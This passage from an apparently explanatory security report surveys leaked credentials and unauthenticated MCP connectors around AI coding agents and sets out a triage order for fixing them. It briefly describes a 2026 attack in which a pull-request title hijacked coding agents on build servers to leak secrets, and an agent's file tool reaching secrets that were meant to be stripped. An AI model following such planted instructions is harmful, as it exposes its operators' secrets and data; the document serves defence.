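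A machine may hold many copies of the same secret. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, a malicious program that spread through npm packages and searched each infected machine for secrets. The 6,943 machines held 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. On average, each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine.

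The owner of a connected system can make a second list from the system's own record of active tokens and when each was last used. If nobody has found one of those tokens on any machine, the search was incomplete.

An inventory of exposed systems goes out of date. When *Exposed by Design* rechecked 464 public connectors after 72 hours, 41.6% had disappeared. Public connectors probably appear and disappear faster than the tokens on a laptop, so we would scan the company's public addresses every day and repeat the rest of the inventory every quarter. When a connector disappears, someone should still revoke its credential, because the credential may keep working long afterward.

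### Credentials in public files

Several groups have counted credentials that agents and their users left publicly accessible. Most of these groups sell security products, so they have a reason to exaggerate the problem, but they describe their methods well enough for readers to interpret the counts.

Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* reports that Hush Security analysed about 82,000 settings files for major coding agents, all from public GitHub repositories. It found that 12% of the fields meant for a token or password contained the credential itself instead of a reference to where it is stored.

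Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's search leaves out forks and most branches and limits the number of results per query. But Hush didn't try to log in with any of the credentials, and some may no longer work.

Of the credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of those with a known expiry policy, 80% don't expire by default. The 53% figure may not apply to a company's internal tokens, which are harder to classify. Of the hardcoded secrets, 55% had no format that identifies a vendor, and these included many tokens for internal connectors.

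GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public MCP configuration files, the count Ganesan cites, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. Some of the others may also work, because GitGuardian can't automatically test many kinds of secret. In its customers' data, a team that dealt only with confirmed secrets would have missed 46% of the ones GitGuardian rated critical.

Not every working credential is urgent. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that 14% of the working credentials (about 300) were PostgreSQL database connection strings and 34% (about 720) were keys for three web search and crawling services. A thief with a search key can run up a bill, but one with a connection string may be able to read or change customer records.

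### Passwords in saved approvals

Saved approvals are a newer place for secrets to collect. When a developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again" in Claude Code, the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project.

The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. Copies in 1,994 repositories, about 2% of those with such a file, contained a total of 2,539 secrets, including a production database password and an administrator's cloud key. Most of the repositories belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also counted 63 affected organisations.

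Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file when it creates one, so people must have created and committed these files by hand. Apiiro says the ignore rule is stored in the developer's own Git settings, not in the project, so it doesn't protect a copy of the project on another machine. Apiiro also reports that Claude co-authored the commit in 539 of 1,105 repositories with real secrets. Cybernews doesn't explain why the total of 1,105 is lower than 1,994. Cherny said the team is looking into how to prevent such leaks.

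The same file also ends up in published packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 46,500 packages. The file appeared in 428 of them, and in 33 of those, about one in 13, it held live credentials.

Most public Claude settings files don't contain credentials, but Apiiro's count shows that some do, so they should be checked even though UpGuard wrote, in its study of 18,470 of them, that they don't contain credentials.

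Secret scanners won't reliably find secrets in the rules saved on each laptop. They mostly look for known key formats and long random strings, so they often miss a password typed into an ordinary database command. Someone should read the saved rules, delete any that contain a secret, and replace that secret.

### Connectors open to the internet

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* gives the original account of a scan by the security company Knostic, which found 1,862 connectors on the public internet. The researchers checked 119 by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a login. The 1,862 figure is widely repeated as the number of connectors without a login. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* presents it as the result of a recent scan, but Anvilogic had already described that scan in August 2025.

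The newer counts are mostly higher, but the methods differ too much for them to show a trend. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* found 12,520 MCP services open without a login on 28 April 2026 and over 21,000 by 6 May. Censys had started collecting data only on 24 April, so much of the rise may come from the scan catching up. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, the 40.55% without authentication amounted to 3,233 connectors. Other searches found far fewer. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports roughly 1,000 from Bitsight, and GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports over 2,000.

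Most of these connectors may be harmless. Censys read their lists of tools but didn't run any, so some may not work, and at least one looked like a trap for attackers. Censys classed 687 services as offering control of the underlying system, though only about 90 had a tool with an obvious name such as `run_command`. *Exposed by Design* reports the same number for command-running tools on a much smaller set of servers, so we wouldn't treat the two figures as independent.

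Most of the open connectors in the measurement study's random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one belonged to a company that had meant to use it internally. Anyone who connected could query over 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Such a connector can look much like a demonstration from the outside, so a company has to check what its own connectors give access to.

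### An order for checking

We would work through the inventory in five levels. A finding that fits several levels belongs in the highest one.

| Level | What belongs here | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connectors reachable from the internet without a login, and valid credentials in public files | Any stranger can use them now |
| 2 | Credentials within an agent's reach that can delete production data or grant access | One mistake or planted instruction can cause the largest loss |
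| 3 | Build servers that run outsiders' code with secrets present | A stranger can start the attack, but only where the project accepts outside changes |
| 4 | Broad read access to sensitive data | A leak is permanent, but the data needs a way out |
| 5 | Everything else | The loss is small or someone can repair it |

Level 1 comes first because nothing else has to go wrong for harm to occur. Strangers look for open connectors. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy systems to record attacks, logged correctly formed MCP greetings from 49 addresses, more than for any other kind of probe in that dataset. The data don't show what people do with the connectors they find.

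The order of checks should depend on how likely each credential is to be misused as well as how much damage it could do. Suppose a publicly exposed key could cost the shop $30,000 and has a 20% chance of misuse each month, for an expected monthly loss of $6,000. A laptop token that can delete the production database could cost $500,000, but with a 0.5% monthly chance of misuse, its expected loss is $2,500. The key should be checked first unless the token's monthly chance of misuse is above 1.2%. These numbers are invented, but a credential that anyone can copy is usually much more likely to be misused than one on a private machine.

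Level 1 contains many findings that don't matter, such as an open connector that reports the weather, and these shouldn't delay anything. The levels are an order for checking, so the first step is to find out what the connector or key gives access to, which often takes a few minutes. If that is nothing of value, the finding drops to level 5.

Level 2 contains tokens like the one the agent found at PocketOS. It comes before build servers because agents on laptops run all day, often with access to several such credentials. A build that holds a production deployment key also belongs in level 2, and we'd check it before the laptops because an outsider can start the build.

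For the remaining builds, a team can often rule out level 3 quickly, since a company that accepts no outside changes has none. The danger is real where outsiders can contribute. Ganesan describes a 2026 attack that used the title of a pull request to take over several coding agents on build servers and make them leak the project's secrets through the code host itself.

Partial protection may not keep secrets safe. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub Action could remove secrets from the environment of the commands it ran, but the agent's file-reading tool could still access them. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128. Microsoft advises treating a build as high-risk if an agent in it reads outsiders' text and the build also has secrets, can read files or can send data out. The safest first action is to take the secrets out of any such build.

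Broad read access comes fourth because data leaks only if the agent also has a way to send it out and either follows an outsider's instruction or acts carelessly. If the session already has all three properties in the Rule of Two, we would move broad read access up to level 2.

Within a level, we would start with the damage that is hardest to undo, so published customer records come before a changed setting that someone can restore. We might make an exception for a quick fix. Suppose two findings each cost an expected $10 for every hour they stay open, and one takes 10 minutes to close while the other takes an hour. If the shop closes the quick one first, the total expected cost is $10 × 1/6 + $10 × 7/6, or about $13. In the other order, it is $10 × 1 + $10 × 7/6, or about $22.

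In general, the total loss is smallest when the team sorts the findings by

expected loss per hour ÷ hours needed to close

and starts with the highest. Here the slow fix should go first only if its finding costs more than six times as much per hour. Nobody knows these hourly losses precisely, but the comparison is often clear enough without them.

### Why vulnerability rankings miss these cases

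Security teams often decide what to fix from three public sources. CVSS, which the scores for agents build on, rates a flaw's severity. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have already used. EPSS and the catalogue cover only flaws with a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability in a particular product. Most published CVSS scores are also for flaws with CVE numbers.

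A valid token with too much scope has no CVE number and no patch to install, because it isn't a software flaw. The connected system is doing what the token's permissions allow. A company can have every program up to date and still have a production password in a public file.

A scanner may find an open connector but give it the lowest severity rating. Tenable's *MCP Server Unauthenticated Access* (2025) describes a check that detects connectors accessible without a login and rates them "Info". It recommends making sure that the access is expected and doesn't reveal sensitive information. The rating is reasonable for a scanner that can't determine the data's value, but a team that reads only the "high" and "critical" results will miss the finding.

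The rankings do cover flaws in the connectors' own software. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports vulnerabilities in connectors for three database products, including missing authentication and unsafe handling of queries. One, in the Apache Pinot connector, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. The open connector with 5,000 customer records also received a CVE number after the researchers reported it. A team should keep using the rankings to decide which connectors to patch, but patching a connector doesn't reduce the permissions of the database account it uses.

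CISA also has a decision method that suits exposed credentials better, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Instead of calculating a score, the analyst answers a few questions and follows a tree to one of four decisions, from "Track" (handle it in the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). The questions are:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
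- Would success give partial or total control?
- How much does the organisation's essential work depend on the system?
- How badly could people be harmed?

SSVC is also meant for software flaws, but most of these questions work for a credential. A leaked password for the shop's order database could give total control of the data, programs can search public repositories for such passwords, and the shop can't sell anything without the database. The method also leaves a record of the reasons, so a second person can see which answer they disagree with.

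When answering SSVC's question about exploitation, we would assume that someone is using any working credential that has been public. Requests made with a stolen token look normal, so a lack of known attacks is weak evidence that nobody is using it. SSVC doesn't account for how long the fix takes, so the team still needs the comparison above to order findings with the same decision.

### Why a leaked credential has to be replaced

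Deleting a password from a file changes only the latest version. Git keeps the earlier ones, and anyone who can read the repository can usually read those too. Hush checked up to seven earlier revisions of 7,681 settings files that held credentials. In 243 of them, or about 3%, a secret removed from the current file was still in the history. Rewriting the history doesn't remove a secret from other people's copies.

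Closing the place where a credential leaked doesn't disable the credential. GitGuardian found credentials in private stores of software images that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. Some of the credentials still worked after the companies closed the stores.

Leaked credentials can last for years. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. It blames the difficulty of replacing them, because the same credential may be in build systems, software images and other teams' settings, and revoking it can break all of these. A careful replacement avoids most of the disruption:

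1. Save the connected system's access logs before they expire.
2. Create a separate credential for each program that needs one, with only the permissions it uses.
3. Move the programs to the new credentials.
4. Revoke the old credential and confirm that a request with it fails.
5. Read the logs back to the day the credential became public, and look for accounts or keys that someone created with it.

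If the logs already show a stranger using the credential, the owner should revoke it first and accept the outage. An attacker who used it to create another credential will still have access after the original is revoked.

### Six findings and one day

Suppose the online shop's first inventory turns up six problems, and one engineer has an eight-hour day to deal with them. The details are invented. The engineer would work in this order:

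| Finding | Level | First action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A connector left over from a demonstration lets anyone on the internet query a reporting database with customers' addresses | 1 | Block outside access at the firewall | 10 minutes |
| A public repository's history contains a working password for the order database, which allows writing | 1 | Replace the password | 1 hour |
| A laptop that runs the agent is logged in to the cloud account as an administrator | 2 | Revoke the login session | 15 minutes |
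| An agent reviews outsiders' pull requests in a build that holds the token for publishing the shop's plugin | 3 | Switch off that build | 10 minutes |
| The agent's environment contains a token that can read every log | 4 | Replace it with one for the payment error log | 1.5 hours |
| A saved approval on a laptop contains the password for the staging database, which holds invented data | 5 | Replace the password and delete the rule | 20 minutes |

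Both level 1 findings could lead to a permanent leak. The password could also let someone delete orders, but replacing it takes longer than blocking the connector. Blocking the connector first delays replacing the password by only 10 minutes, whereas the other order would let strangers query customers' addresses for another hour.

A developer deleted the password from the repository two weeks ago and thought that fixed the problem. Replacing the password takes an hour because the website also uses it, so the engineer has to give the website a new account before disabling the old one.

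Dealing with the administrator login would take only 15 minutes, so by the same calculation it should wait only if the expected harm per hour from the exposed password is more than four times as high. We think it is, because strangers have had at least two weeks to find the password, whereas the login becomes dangerous only if the agent makes a mistake or someone steers it. The team can also stop using the agent on that laptop until the engineer gets to the login.

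Switching off the build makes outside contributors wait for a review. Later, the team can run the agent in a build without secrets and publish the plugin from a separate one. The engineer should also replace the publishing token, since an earlier pull request could have exposed it.

The log token has the "Viewer" role, so before revoking it, the engineer checks for unfamiliar alerts that could be sending entries outside the company. Replacing the token is fairly quick because the shop already has a narrower role from the earlier review. The staging password comes last because a thief could damage only a database that the team can rebuild.

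The six first actions take about three and a half hours. We'd spend most of the remaining time on the logs for the connector and the order database, because closing an exposure doesn't show whether anyone has already used it. If someone copied customers' details, the shop may have a legal deadline to report it. In the European Union, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to notify the regulator.

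If the order database accepts connections only from the shop's own servers, a stranger can't use the leaked password directly. The finding would then drop only to level 2, because an agent that can reach those servers could still use the password to delete orders. The engineer could then revoke the administrator login first, but would still have to replace the password that day.
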